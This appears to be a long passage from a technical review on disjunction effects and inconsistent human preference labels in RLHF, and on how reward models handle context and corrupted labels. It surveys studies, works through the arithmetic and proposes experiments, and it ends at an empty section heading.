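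The evidence is weak, however, because the experiment gave a disjunction effect little chance to appear. The effect can appear only in a pair where people prefer the same drive whether the car is skilled or clumsy. These pairs were meant to make people think about the car's abilities, and they set speed against safety, so people have reason to prefer one drive if the car is skilled and the other if it is clumsy. A single video also gives only a hint of the car's skill, and averaging each person's answers over many pairs would hide a reversal on any one pair.

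Using an agent's ability as the state raises another problem. Participants read that their preferences would help improve the car. If the state is how well the car will drive after training, the label can affect it, much as buying the property affects the election in Jeffrey's example. The sure-thing principle then no longer applies. A proper test would need a state that labels can't change, such as whether the car has an unusually wide turning circle, and would put the same people in all three conditions.

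Dandekar and colleagues also simulated how such beliefs affect a trained agent. The agent had to cross a grid to a goal without falling off a cliff, and it made random moves at a fixed rate. Simulated annotators labelled its paths according to the rate they believed it had. When the agent made no random moves, annotators with the correct belief produced an average return of 7.9, compared with 1.7 to 3.5 for three wrong beliefs. The correct belief also produced the highest return when the rate was 30% or 50%. At 10%, however, annotators who wrongly believed that the agent made no random moves produced a return of 3.1, compared with 1.5 for those who knew the true rate. Annotators' beliefs can therefore change the trained policy considerably, even when their goals are the same.

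### Ratings before and after the outcome

*RLHS*, which proposed training chatbots on hindsight feedback, also reports an experiment in which 200 people gave ratings before and after learning an outcome. Participants shopped for a product that met a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but they couldn't see the products' features and had to ask a chatbot. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback and half used one trained on hindsight feedback, with a language model supplying the training labels for both. Participants decided whether to buy and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated again.

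| Chatbot trained on | Rating before | Rating after | Buyers who regretted the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Hindsight feedback | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

People can produce a drop as large as the one from 3.74 to 2.65 without violating the sure-thing principle. Suppose a buyer would give a rating of 4.5 after a good outcome and 1.5 after a bad one. A rating of 3.74 before the outcome is known then fits a belief that the chance of a good outcome is 75%, and an average of 2.65 afterwards fits an actual rate of 38%. This buyer averages correctly over the two outcomes but was misled about their probabilities, which is how *RLHS* explains the drop.

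The second row supports this reading. With the more truthful chatbot, the average rating barely changed when people learned the outcome, as expected utility predicts for people with accurate beliefs. This is mildly reassuring about human ratings in general, but an average can also stay steady when individuals violate the principle in opposite directions, and people who didn't buy learned nothing new.

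The counterpart of a disjunction effect in ratings would be a person giving a higher score before learning the outcome than they would give after either outcome, or a lower score than they would give after either. Each participant saw only one outcome, so the data can't show this. Participants also rated one conversation instead of choosing between two. A test would ask each person to compare two pieces of advice before learning the outcome and again under each outcome. People can't unlearn an outcome, so at least one of the later judgements would have to be about an imagined case.

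### Labels made up on the spot

All these comparisons assume that an annotator who has learned nothing new would give the same label again. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) show in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* that this is often false. They distinguish genuine preferences from "non-attitudes", where the annotator has no opinion but answers anyway; preferences that the annotator constructs on the spot from whatever comes to mind; and mistakes with the task.

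One of the datasets Ghafouri and colleagues used is PRISM, in which annotators rated chatbot responses from 1 to 100. Some annotators rated the same response to the same prompt more than once. The researchers examined 44 repeats in which the two scores differed by at least 15 points, and classed 57% as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed preferences. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 and then at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. These percentages cover only repeats with inconsistent scores, so they don't show what share of all labels are non-attitudes.

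In the other dataset, PluriHarms, people rated prompts from 0 to 100 by how harmful they were. When the same person rated two prompts that made the same request in different words, the scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. For two requests about overriding a reactor's safety controls, the scores differed that much in 24% of cases, and one person scored them 100 and 0.

A disjunction effect would be a special kind of constructed preference, in which knowing the state changes which reasons come to mind. Wording effects make it harder to detect, because telling an annotator a fact adds words to the page, and the words alone may change the label. A test would need a comparison in which the added sentence is irrelevant, and some exact repeats to measure how often annotators reverse their choice when nothing has changed.

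Ghafouri and colleagues also examined how unstable ratings affect majority labels. They scored each annotator by how much their ratings varied within a type of harm, relative to how much they varied across random sets of prompts. Annotators in the less consistent half rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average. According to the paper's main text, filtering out inconsistent annotators flipped the majority label between harmful and not harmful on 18.6% of prompts.

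The appendix gives different numbers. In a simulation that repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt, the verdict changed on 17 prompts when all five came from the more consistent half, and on 11 when they came from the less consistent half. The headline figure of 18.6% matches the 17 prompts alone if the set had about 91 prompts, or all 28 if it had about 150. It may therefore combine both counts, in which case filtering alone changed about 11% of the verdicts.

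The consistency score is also questionable because it compares ratings of different prompts on the same theme. An annotator who carefully separates mild prompts from severe ones can look less consistent than one who gives them all the same score, so filtering may remove careful annotators along with careless ones. *PluriHarms* (2026), which introduced the dataset, found that models adapted to individual annotators predicted their ratings considerably better than a consensus did, so at least part of the disagreement reflects stable differences between people. Its annotators were all based in the United States and rated prompts instead of choosing between responses.

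The 18.6% figure shows that with five annotators per prompt, a majority label can depend heavily on whose answers the developer keeps. It doesn't estimate how often a disjunction effect would change a preference label, because the study didn't vary what annotators knew about the user.

### Language models as annotators

A language model would be much easier to test than a person, because it can judge the same pair many times in separate conversations with no memory of its earlier answers. However, no published study appears to have tested whether AI judges show a disjunction effect when they compare responses.

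The reversals by AI judges in *Contextualized Evaluations* do not show that context alone changed the judgments, because Malaviya and colleagues also changed the instructions when they added context. Judges without context were asked which response was better. Judges with context were told to check which follow-up answers each response incorporated and choose the response that incorporated more. Ties fell from 6–8% to below 1%, which suggests that the new instructions changed how the judges decided. To isolate the effect of context, a test would have to use the same instructions in every condition.

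Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLMs with Cognitive-Affective Personality Inference for Simulating Human Social-Psychological Behavior*, came closer to the original experiments. They had four language models play Shafir and Tversky's prisoner's dilemma as participants, with the other player's move known or unknown. They wanted the models to imitate people, so they scored them on how closely their results matched the human ones. The best score for this game was 0.91 out of 1.

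A high score of this kind doesn't show that the models reversed their choices. People cooperated 3% and 16% of the time for the other player's two known moves, and 37% of the time when the move was unknown. A model with rates of 3%, 16% and 16% would show no disjunction effect, but its average error would be only 7 points, giving it a score of 0.93 if only the rates counted. To test for reversals, researchers would need to report each simulated player's three choices. Even then, a model told to behave like a particular person may act differently from one told to judge responses, and its training data may have described the experiment.

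Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested a related kind of consistency in seven recent models. In one task, a model read reports on a claim along with the past record of each source. In separate conversations, it estimated the probability that the claim was true, the probability that a source was careful, the probability that the claim was true if that source was careful, and the probability that it was true if the source was careless. The first estimate should equal the average of the last two, weighted by the probability that the source is careful. The law of total probability applies directly here, unlike in the gamble, because the model only supposes that the source is careful instead of being told so.

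The two most consistent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, missed this average by less than 2 percentage points on typical items. Claude Haiku 5.5 missed it by 0.37 in log-odds, or about 9 points for probabilities near 50%. Four of the seven models had errors that persisted when Potash reworded the questions, though GPT-6.1 Sol's were small.

Most errors of this size would not be disjunction effects. Suppose a claim is 60% likely if the source is careful and 30% likely if it is careless, and the source is equally likely to be either. The overall probability is then 45%, so an estimate of 52% is wrong, but it still lies between 30% and 60%. The counterpart of a disjunction effect would be an estimate outside that range, and anyone could count how often this happens using the published items and code. Testing preferences would require asking annotators which of two responses is better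 when they know the source is careful, when they know it is careless, and when they don't know which it is.

Anyone running such a test would have to interpret the judge's probabilities with caution. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) warns that a model that must pick one of two answers may put almost all its probability on one of them, so the apparent spread of answers is an artefact of the format. If a judge picks A 99% of the time in both known states and B 99% of the time in the unknown state, it has reversed its choice, but the 99% is only weak evidence of how strongly it favours either response.

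The result may also depend on the type of model and the prompt. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that models that reason before answering satisfied axioms of rational choice more often than models that do not, across several model families and sizes. It also found that prompting models to simulate mild fear made them refuse every gamble. A test of AI judges would therefore need to include models with and without reasoning, and use the instructions developers give AI judges when collecting labels.

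## What trained reward models do with context-dependent labels

A reward model can in theory fit any pattern of labels as long as the prompt contains what the annotator knew, but whether a trained model does so depends on whether it uses that part of the prompt. Researchers have tested this with preferences that reverse when the context changes. They have also trained reward models on deliberately corrupted labels, though apparently never with disjunction effects.

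### Averaging over what the user might mean

Pitis and colleagues, who define the value of an ambiguous prompt as an average, start from the user's intent. If annotators know the intent, the Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that they prefer response A to response B. A prompt x usually fits several intents, and a piece of context z, such as "the user is a doctor", narrows them down. Write Δ(x) for the true difference in value between A and B given only the prompt, and Δ_z for the difference once the context is also known. Expected utility requires that

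Δ(x) = Σ p(z | x) · Δ_z,

where p(z | x) is the probability of context z given the prompt. Like any such average, this has the sure-thing principle built in. Pitis and colleagues defend it as a model of ideal annotation, not as a description of standard RLHF.

They use it to split a reward model's error into two parts. Suppose the model estimates the differences as Δ̂_z and the context probabilities as p̂(z | x), and combines them in the same way to get Δ̂(x). Then

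|Δ(x) − Δ̂(x)| ≤ Σ p(z | x) · |Δ_z − Δ̂_z| + Σ |Δ̂_z| · |p(z | x) − p̂(z | x)|.

The first sum is the model's average error in predicting preferences when it knows the context. The second is its error in inferring the context, which counts for more when the preference in that context is strong. If a model predicts preferences accurately given the context, its remaining error comes from inferring the context. Pitis and colleagues suggest that paying annotators to write down the missing context may be better than having them rank more responses to vague prompts.

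This argument fails when labels show a disjunction effect. In the gambling example, a model with exact values for both known-state differences and the odds has no error of either kind, yet it predicts 0.58 for the unknown state, where the labels imply −0.58. It follows from the algebra that, to cover real labels, the bound would need a third term for the gap between annotators' preference in the unknown state and the average of their known-state preferences. Nobody seems to have measured the size of this gap for text.

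### Whether reward models use the context

Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo generate more than 20,000 examples in matched pairs to test whether models use context at all. The two examples in a pair share a prompt and two responses but have different contexts, and the better response in one context is the worse one in the other. In one pair, a student asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The response about nutrition and history is better for a nutrition class, while the response about profits is better for a business competition.

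The context was either a short criterion or a longer scenario. Without the context, every model chose the correct response about half the time, as the design guarantees. The table shows how often each model chose correctly with the context.

| Model | Short criterion | Longer scenario |
|---|---|---|
| UltraRM, a reward model | 87.6% | 77.3% |
| Mistral reward model | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| Mistral reward model after further training | 98.5% | 96.2% |
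| GPT-4 Turbo as judge | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| People, on 100 examples each | 97% | 95% |

The further training used about 34,000 examples, many from the same source as the test, which inflates the result. On a separate dataset, the same training raised accuracy from 67.9% to 78.7%. So a scalar reward model can learn to use context much better than it does by default.

Pitis and colleagues also took pairs from Chatbot Arena and added an instruction to reward bad answers. The original Mistral reward model agreed with the site's visitors 78% of the time without the instruction and 65% with it. After the further training, the model still agreed with them 52% of the time when given the instruction, whereas a model that followed it would have disagreed on most pairs.

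The matched pairs can't reveal a disjunction effect, because the preference always differs between the two known states.

Those models date from 2024 or earlier, but newer reward models still have trouble with context. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) wrote four responses to each task in different styles, then wrote a prompt to suit each one. The best of 24 reward models and judges ranked the suitable response above another 70% of the time (chance is 50%) and picked it out of all four 49% of the time (chance is 25%).

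Models can also miss a relevant fact among many others, and in a real conversation a pending test result might be one line among hundreds. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested two trained reward models and four language models acting as judges on invented users. With no information about the user, the best model was right 42% of the time. With a full profile, including about 200 statements of the user's values, it reached about 75%. Given only the relevant statements, the best models exceeded 99%, partly because the researchers kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 judged perfectly under that condition. When one response matched the user's values and the other matched their preferred style, the models favoured style by about 33 percentage points.

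A reward model can reach high accuracy with context without using the context correctly. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied reward models that read a user's past choices before scoring new responses. On one dataset, adding these choices raised training accuracy from 48% to 97%. But when they swapped "chosen" and "rejected" throughout the history, so that it described a user with the opposite tastes, only 14% of the correct predictions changed. The researchers suspect that the models used shortcuts such as the topics of earlier questions. Similarly, a reward model could learn to associate "I haven't heard yet" with cautious answers without learning anything about what the user hasn't heard.

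Some reward models' scores depend little on the question. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) found that deleting the whole problem from the input generally changed the scores of reasoning solutions less than deleting some of the solution's steps did.

A reward model that underuses the context will weaken a disjunction effect in the labels, but it may not remove it. Suppose its scores are a weighted average of those it would learn with the annotator's knowledge in the prompt and those it would learn without it. In the gambling example, the score for playing minus the score for stopping in the unknown state is −0.58 with that knowledge and 0.19 without it. The average is negative if the scores learned with context get at least a quarter of the weight. The model then prefers stopping in the unknown state while still preferring to play in both known states. Real networks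 may not combine scores this way, but the example suggests that even weak use of context can preserve the reversal.

### Choices that people don't remember making

A reward model can only be as good as its labels, and people may not know why they chose the labels they did. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 online workers to each compare 20 pairs of AI responses and explain some of their choices. Four times per worker, the explanation page presented the rejected response as the one the worker had chosen. Workers objected in only 9% of these 200 cases. Psychologists call this choice blindness, and had earlier shown it with photographs of faces.

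The other 91% of cases comprised 34.5% in which the explanation fitted the response the person had really chosen, 21% in which it fitted the swapped one, and 35.5% in which it was too vague to tell. The page also hid the other response, so some people may have forgotten which text they had read. The experiment shows that an annotator's explanation is a poor check on a label, which weakens the evidence from the reasons that evaluators wrote for Malaviya and colleagues. It doesn't show that ordinary labels are wrong, because the swap came after the choice.

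Wu then told fifteen language models acting as judges that they had chosen the response they had rejected. Nine accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33% of the time. Their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. When Wu removed it and left only the choice, DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, though six models still detected nearly every false claim. Asking for explanations therefore isn't a reliable check on every AI judge either. These models are old, and newer ones may behave differently.

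### Corrupted labels and held-out accuracy

Developers usually check a reward model by its held-out accuracy, which is how often it scores the chosen response above the rejected one on labelled pairs not used in training. Wu tested how well this measure reveals bad labels. He trained two reward models, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion, on about 160,000 pairs from Anthropic's public dataset after swapping "chosen" and "rejected" in a random share of them.

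In Wu's experiments, swapping 16% of the labels for the smaller model, or 33% for the larger one, halved the average score difference between chosen and rejected responses. Accuracy changed little, falling for the smaller model by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped and by 4.5 points with 30%. But the model trained with 10% swapped ranked 11% of test pairs differently from the one trained on clean labels, although some of this may be ordinary variation between training runs.

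Simple arithmetic explains why the two measures separate. If a share p of annotators prefers A and someone swaps a random share s of the labels, then the share preferring A becomes

p + s · (1 − 2p).

If p = 69% of labels favor A and s = 30% of all labels are then swapped at random, 57.6% favor A. The best-fitting score difference falls from 0.80 to 0.31, but A still scores higher. Random swaps shrink score differences but don't reverse them unless more than half the labels are swapped. A model trained on noisier labels should learn smaller differences, so a halved difference isn't by itself a sign that it ranks responses badly.

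A disjunction effect reverses preferences in one condition and leaves the others alone, so the errors it causes are concentrated rather than random. Wu tested a different kind of concentrated error by swapping 30% of labels, either on the pairs with the smallest score differences or on those with the largest. The smaller model ranked 40% of test pairs differently from the clean model when the swaps were on the closest pairs, and 23% when they were on the furthest apart. This is surprising, since reversing a close call should do less damage than reversing a clear one, and the result needs repeating. But it suggests that the damage depends on which labels are wrong as well as how many.

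Held-out accuracy would probably not reveal whether a reward model has learned a disjunction effect. Suppose that 2% of test pairs leave a state unknown and that, as in the gamble, 64% of their labels favor stopping. A reward model that scores stopping higher on these pairs agrees with 64% of the labels, and one that scores playing higher agrees with 36%. The second model's overall accuracy is therefore lower by 28% of 2%, or 0.56 points. Wu's test set has 8,552 pairs, on which the standard error of an accuracy near 67% is about half a point, so a developer could not tell whether a drop of this size came from chance or from a systematic failure on users who don't know something.

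A larger test set would make the estimate more precise, but it wouldn't show which answer is right. If the test labels contain the disjunction effect, a model that copies it scores higher than one that corrects it. Neither behaviour affects the score if the test set has no unknown-state prompts.

A reward model's accuracy also only loosely predicts how well the trained policy will perform. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points out that accuracy treats all wrong rankings as equally harmful, although some do no harm and a few even help the policy learn. Measures that account for these differences usually predicted the policy's performance better, but sometimes still poorly. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, likewise found that more accurate reward models didn't necessarily produce better policies.

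Wu examined a simpler use of the scores, in which a system generates up to 64 responses and keeps the one with the highest score. When the model used for selection was trained with half the labels swapped, the kept responses were no better than random picks, as scored by the model trained on clean labels. But the corrupted model's own scores for the kept responses kept rising as the number of candidates grew. Its scores tended to rise with response length, with a rank correlation of 0.39.

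Even with ordinary labels, reward models can rely on features such as length and jargon more than people do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that such features had an average correlation of +0.36 with trained models' preferences and −0.12 with people's. When the state is unknown and the labels are split almost evenly, the model's choice may therefore depend on which response is longer.

### When a truthful judge distorts probabilities

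Training on comparisons can distort a model's probabilities even when the judge makes no mistakes. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied a world model, which predicts the results of actions rather than scoring responses. The model read a description of a robot arm pushing a cube past another object and gave a probability to each of twelve outcomes. Each push had 80 possible combinations of friction, delay and position error, so the researchers could calculate the true probabilities. The model's probabilities were already close to these before the comparison training.

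The researchers then trained the model further on comparisons. For each comparison, the simulation produced an outcome, and the judge picked whichever of two candidates was closer to it. The Bradley-Terry training treated the picked candidate as the winner. In the main experiment, the total probability the model gave to outcomes that never occurred for a given push rose from under 1% to 39% in one run and 43% in another. Training on the same comparisons with a formula that included the judge's rule kept this probability below 1%.

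Suppose a cube ends up on the left half the time and on the right half the time, but never in the middle. If a judge compares "middle" with "left", "left" wins when the cube is on the left and "middle" wins when it is on the right, because "middle" is closer, so each wins half the time. The same holds for the other pairs, so Bradley-Terry training gives each of the three outcomes a probability of one third, even though the cube never ends up in the middle.

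More comparisons didn't help, because the distorted probabilities are the best fit under the training method. Before training, Shi and colleagues calculated that this fit would put an average of 37.9% probability on outcomes that never occur, close to what they later observed. The actual outcome is a hidden context here, since only the judge sees it. Siththaranjan and colleagues' Borda result applies to rankings learned with hidden context when every pair is equally common. But Shi and colleagues drew most candidates from the model's own predictions, and the best-fitting ranking differed from the Borda ranking in 107 of 153 conditions.

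The practical loss varied. When the robot refused any push above a fixed risk level, it wrongly refused about 13% of the time, compared with 1.7% before the comparisons. Choosing a new risk level removed most of the loss but required knowing the true probabilities. After the researchers excluded physically impossible outcomes, the average loss at the fixed risk level fell below 1 point of utility, but the Bradley-Terry model still put about 29 points more probability than the alternative did on outcomes that never occur.

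This study isn't direct evidence about disjunction effects, because its judge follows a single consistent rule. A reward model's scores also aren't outcome probabilities. But the result is a reason not to treat scores learned from comparisons as quantities, as a system does when it averages the scores for known states to decide what to do in an unknown state. The successful alternative also depended on knowing how the judge decides. For human annotators, this would require a good model of how people choose when they don't know the state, and the gambling experiments haven't produced one.

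### Training on labels with a known bias

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing what a disjunction effect would do in training. It used multiple-choice questions designed to trigger 29 kinds of cognitive bias, and simulated annotators who preferred the biased answer in 75% of labels. A small Mistral model gave the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time before training and 1.8% after ordinary RLHF, so training turned a 75% majority in the labels into near-unanimity in the answers. When trained on equal numbers of biased and unbiased labels, the model gave the unbiased answer 47.9% of the time.

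The proposed remedy is to have a language model estimate how likely each chosen answer is to reflect a bias, and to give suspicious labels less weight. This raised the share of unbiased answers to 67.6%, even with three biased labels to every unbiased one. The gains depended on how accurately the model detected each bias. Compared with ordinary RLHF, the method gained over 80 points on the 21 biases that the model recognised with more than 85% accuracy, but at most 1 point on the four where it was close to guessing.

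This kind of detector would probably miss disjunction effects because it examines one comparison at a time. In the cholesterol example, it would examine the choice to wait, which is reasonable in itself, without the two known-state choices that conflict with it.

### The missing experiment

No one appears to have published a study of a reward model trained on labels known to contain disjunction effects. Simulated labels would be a cheap way to start. A researcher could write several thousand prompts that each depend on one fact with two possible values, such as whether a medical test was positive. Each prompt would have three versions, one for each value and a third in which the user doesn't know the value. The same pair of responses would be compared in all three versions.

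One group of reward models would train on labels that favour acting over waiting 69% and 59% of the time in the two known states and 36% in the unknown state, as in the original gamble. A control group would train on the same labels, except that the unknown state would favour acting 64% of the time. On new prompts about facts that neither group has seen, a perfect fit would make the score for acting minus the score for waiting −0.58 in the unknown state for the first group and 0.58 for the second. The results would show whether a network applies the reversal to new topics or smooths it out, which can't be determined from the mathematics alone.

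Some test prompts should mention an irrelevant unknown, such as a football score the user hasn't heard. If the first group also favours waiting on these prompts, it has learned to react to the wording. To separate real reversals from noise, the researcher could adapt the method Potash used for probabilities, asking each question in three wordings and subtracting the variation the wording causes.

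The researcher could then reduce the share of training prompts with the effect in steps from 100% to 1% and record held-out accuracy at each step. This would show how common the effect must be before the usual check reveals it. Training a policy on each reward model would show how often the policy advises users to wait when they know the fact and when they don't.

The last step would be to collect human labels with the within-person test described earlier, including exact repeats and leaving some weeks between versions. If labelers reverse their choices no more often in the unknown state than on the repeats, there is no effect for a reward model to learn. If they reverse them more often, the simulations would indicate whether a reward model is likely to learn an effect of that size.

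## Tests that would detect a mismatch

A test for a mismatch should start with the labels. If a reward model scores one response higher than the other in both known states but lower in the unknown state, the reversal may be the model's error or an accurate reflection of its annotators' labels.

### One pair in three conditions

A three-condition test could use the query "Is coffee good for you?", which Malaviya and colleagues paired with a follow-up question about hypertension. Suppose response A recommends at most two cups a day and none after lunch, while response B describes coffee's antioxidants and its effect on alertness. The same annotators compare A with B three times, each time with a different note beside the query.

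| Condition | Note to the annotator | A choice that would show the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Present | The user has hypertension | A, because a limit protects their blood pressure |
| Absent | The user does not have hypertension | A, because a limit protects their sleep |
| Unstated | None | B, because it is more interesting to read |

If A is better both when hypertension is known to be present and when it is known to be absent, A should also be preferred when the state is unknown, however common hypertension is. A reversal in the unknown case violates the sure-thing principle only if the test meets three conditions.

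The known states have to cover every case the annotator might imagine when the state is unknown. Human checkers judged only about 75% of Malaviya and colleagues' answer sets complete. For a query about how long a child will take to speak with therapy, the listed reasons for the therapy were speech delay, autism and hearing impairment, but not brain injury. An annotator could prefer A for all three listed reasons and B for a brain injury, and so reasonably choose B when the reason is unknown. Even a yes-or-no question about hypertension can leave a gap, because annotators may read "does not have hypertension" as "is healthy". A pregnant user with normal blood pressure would then fit neither note. Adding "nothing else is known about their health" to both notes should help.

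The two responses also have to stay the same across all three conditions. Malaviya and colleagues did this in the setting where only the evaluators saw the context. However, their human evaluators with context first had to check each response against every follow-up answer, while those without context did not, so the task changed along with the information. A cleaner test would ask only for the preference.

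Finally, revealing the state must not change what either response would do for the user. Putting the fact in the user's message can easily violate this requirement, because a response that ignores hypertension seems careless if the user wrote "I have hypertension" but merely general if the user never mentioned it. Putting the fact in a note that only the annotator sees avoids this problem because the conversation stays the same.

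Clarifying questions fail this last condition. Suppose response C asks, "Do you have high blood pressure?" The question helps the assistant tailor its next answer if the user hasn't said, but wastes the user's time if they have just said. An annotator can therefore prefer A to C in both known states and C to A in the unknown state without violating the sure-thing principle, because C is less useful when the state is known. A private note doesn't fully solve the problem, since annotators who already know the answer may still see the question as pointless. The simplest solution is to leave clarifying questions out of the test. Researchers could separately show annotators whole exchanges, including the reply that follows the question, to find out whether they like such questions even when the answer wouldn't change the advice.

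The unknown condition is best run both with and without a note that the user may or may not have hypertension. Annotators who see no note, as in ordinary labelling, may never think of hypertension. Those who see it at least know which fact is missing, much as Broekaert and colleagues told their participants that the first bet had been either won or lost. The version without the note is a better guide to what a reward model learns from real labels, while the version with it is a fairer test of the principle. A reversal that appears only without the note suggests that annotators overlooked the fact.

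Each annotator should judge the three conditions days or weeks apart, in random order. Order changed the results of the later gamble experiments, and if *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty* is right, an annotator who has just judged both known states may no longer show the effect.

### What group percentages can show

If each annotator sees only one condition, the test produces three percentages. The usual formula for comparing two of them gives the number of labels needed per condition:

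n = [1.96 · √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true shares choosing A, and p̄ is their average. The constants correspond to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The required n is about 73 for a drop from 59% in the less popular known state to 36% in the unknown state, as in the original gamble. It is about 470 for a drop from 47% to 38%, as in Lambdin and Burdsal's replication. These numbers assume that every label comes from a different person.

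Such a sample detects only the population-level dip, which a group of consistent annotators can also produce.

The disjunction law of Gelastopoulos and Le Mens can sometimes rule out this explanation. Suppose 85% of annotators choose A when hypertension is present and 75% when it is absent. Under the law, at least 85% + 75% − 100% = 60% should choose A when hypertension status is unstated. If only 45% do, at least 15% of annotators must prefer A in both known states and B in the unknown one.

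Showing that a rate is below the minimum the law allows takes more labels than showing that it dropped. About 41 labels per condition would be enough to detect the fall from 75% to 45%. Showing that 45% is below the minimum of 60% takes about 200 per condition, because that minimum is estimated from two samples. No sample would be large enough to show a violation with the gamble's rates of 69%, 59% and 36%, because 36% is above the law's minimum of 28%.

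The law is therefore most useful for pairs where large majorities prefer the same response in both known states. If both shares are 90%, for example, the share in the unknown state can't fall below 80% without violations. Researchers could find such pairs with a pilot study, but they would need new labels for the test. If annotators are indifferent between the responses in many pairs, and each pair gets 25 pilot labels in each known state, A will win a majority in both states for about a quarter of these pairs by chance. A's average share in those pilot labels will be 58%, but its average share for the same pairs in the unknown state will be 50%. Researchers who reused the pilot labels would therefore find a false eight-point drop.

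Even with fresh labels, the overall percentages can satisfy the law of total probability while individual annotators violate it, because violations in opposite directions cancel out. Detecting these violations requires each annotator's answers in all three conditions.

### Repeating the same judgement

One answer per condition is still not enough to identify violators. Tversky and Shafir's eight answer patterns occur almost exactly as often as they would if each answer were drawn independently, with 27% observed against 26% expected for the classic violation. A chi-square test gives 0.25 on 4 degrees of freedom. Even independent draws would fit this closely less than 1% of the time, so some of the closeness must be luck.

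These answers could come from a group in which about a quarter of people have a stable disjunction effect and would give the same three answers every time, or from one in which everyone has the same tendencies and answers partly at random. If researchers asked all three questions again, nearly everyone who had shown the pattern would repeat it in the first group, but only 26% would in the second.

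*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small repeat test with real preference labels. Participants compared two answers to their own ChatGPT queries, one written with access to stored facts about the participant and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

| First judgement | Preferred the same response again |
|---|---|
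| Much better | 34 of 46 (74%) |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (59%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68%) |

The other 32% of labels changed over three days, even though participants saw the same information. Some of these may have moved to a tie instead of reversing, because participants could also answer "about the same".

Carelessness may not be the main reason annotators give inconsistent preferences. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they rated pairs again after a long delay, with the responses in reverse order, every new rating was within one point of the old one. They also gave the top score to 46 of 48 pairs of identical responses. Judging similarity is a different task from choosing a preferred response, but these results loosely suggest that people can read two responses consistently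 and still be unsure which they prefer. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that qualified evaluators struggled to keep consistent preferences between complex, high-quality responses.

True-and-error models use repeats to separate unstable answers from real violations. Birnbaum and Bahra (2012), in *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency*, assume that a person has one true preference about a question throughout a block of trials, but gives the wrong answer with some probability e below one half. Each question appears twice in a block, with many others in between. The two answers differ when exactly one of them is an error, so

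share of changed answers = 2e(1 − e),

whichever option the person truly prefers. If 32% of answers change, e is 0.2. This would also be the error rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* if every change there was a reversal and nobody's true preference changed over the three days.

Birnbaum and Bahra illustrate the correction with two invented people. In each of 20 blocks, both people make two choices in which one gamble is plainly worse because it offers lower chances of winning large prizes.

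| | Jane | Joe |
|---|---|---|
| Worse gamble chosen | 13 of 40 times | 12 of 40 times |
| Blocks where the answer changed | 9 | 4 |
| Estimated error rate | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Blocks with two bad choices expected from errors alone | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Blocks with two bad choices observed | 2 | 4 |

Jane makes slightly more bad choices than Joe, but errors can explain all of hers. Joe repeats his bad choices too often for errors to explain, so he must sometimes prefer the worse gamble.

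The same paper used repeated choices to test a special case of Savage's P2 on 102 students. In one comparison, a risky gamble offered equal chances of $2, $5 or $95, and a safer one offered equal chances of $2, $30 or $35. The median student chose the risky gamble 24% of the time. When the shared prize of $2 was raised to $98 in both gambles, the figure rose to 94%, although under P2 a shared prize should make no difference. Across all such comparisons, 75 of the 102 students individually showed a significant tendency in this direction. Repeated judgements can therefore detect stable violations of P2 in individuals. These violations are not disjunction effects, because the students do not learn the outcome of any event between the two choices.

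To apply the method to preference labels, researchers would show annotators each of the three conditions twice, giving six judgements and 64 possible patterns of answers. The model has ten free parameters, seven for the shares of annotators with each of the eight true patterns and three for the error rates. Each condition needs its own error rate because annotators may be less reliable when they don't know the state. The researchers would fit this model, then refit it with the two true patterns that violate the sure-thing principle set to zero. If the fit becomes clearly worse, some annotators have a true disjunction effect.

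Repeating the test helps distinguish true violators from annotators who gave the pattern by mistake. If the error rate is 0.2 in every condition, a true violator answers A, A, B in 0.8³, or 51%, of rounds. An annotator with any other true pattern gives those answers in at most 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 13%, of rounds. If one annotator in ten is a true violator, someone who gives the pattern once has at least a 31% chance of being one. The chance is at least 64% if they give it twice in a row, and at least 88% if they give it three times in a row.

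Measuring how common violators are doesn't require classifying each person. Detecting a true rate of 10% by counting annotators who give the pattern twice would take about 290 people, or about 1,700 judgements plus the unrelated ones in between. Fitting the full model should take fewer people because it uses all the patterns.

The model can also be wrong. It predicts that changes from A to B are as common as changes from B to A. If one direction is much more common, annotators are probably learning or tiring between repeats. Some annotators may also have no true preference, only a probability of choosing A, as Broekaert and colleagues assume. Someone whose probability is near 50% will change their answer about half the time. Many repeats can still show whether such an annotator's probability of choosing A in the unknown state lies between their probabilities in the known states.

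### Auditing the reward model

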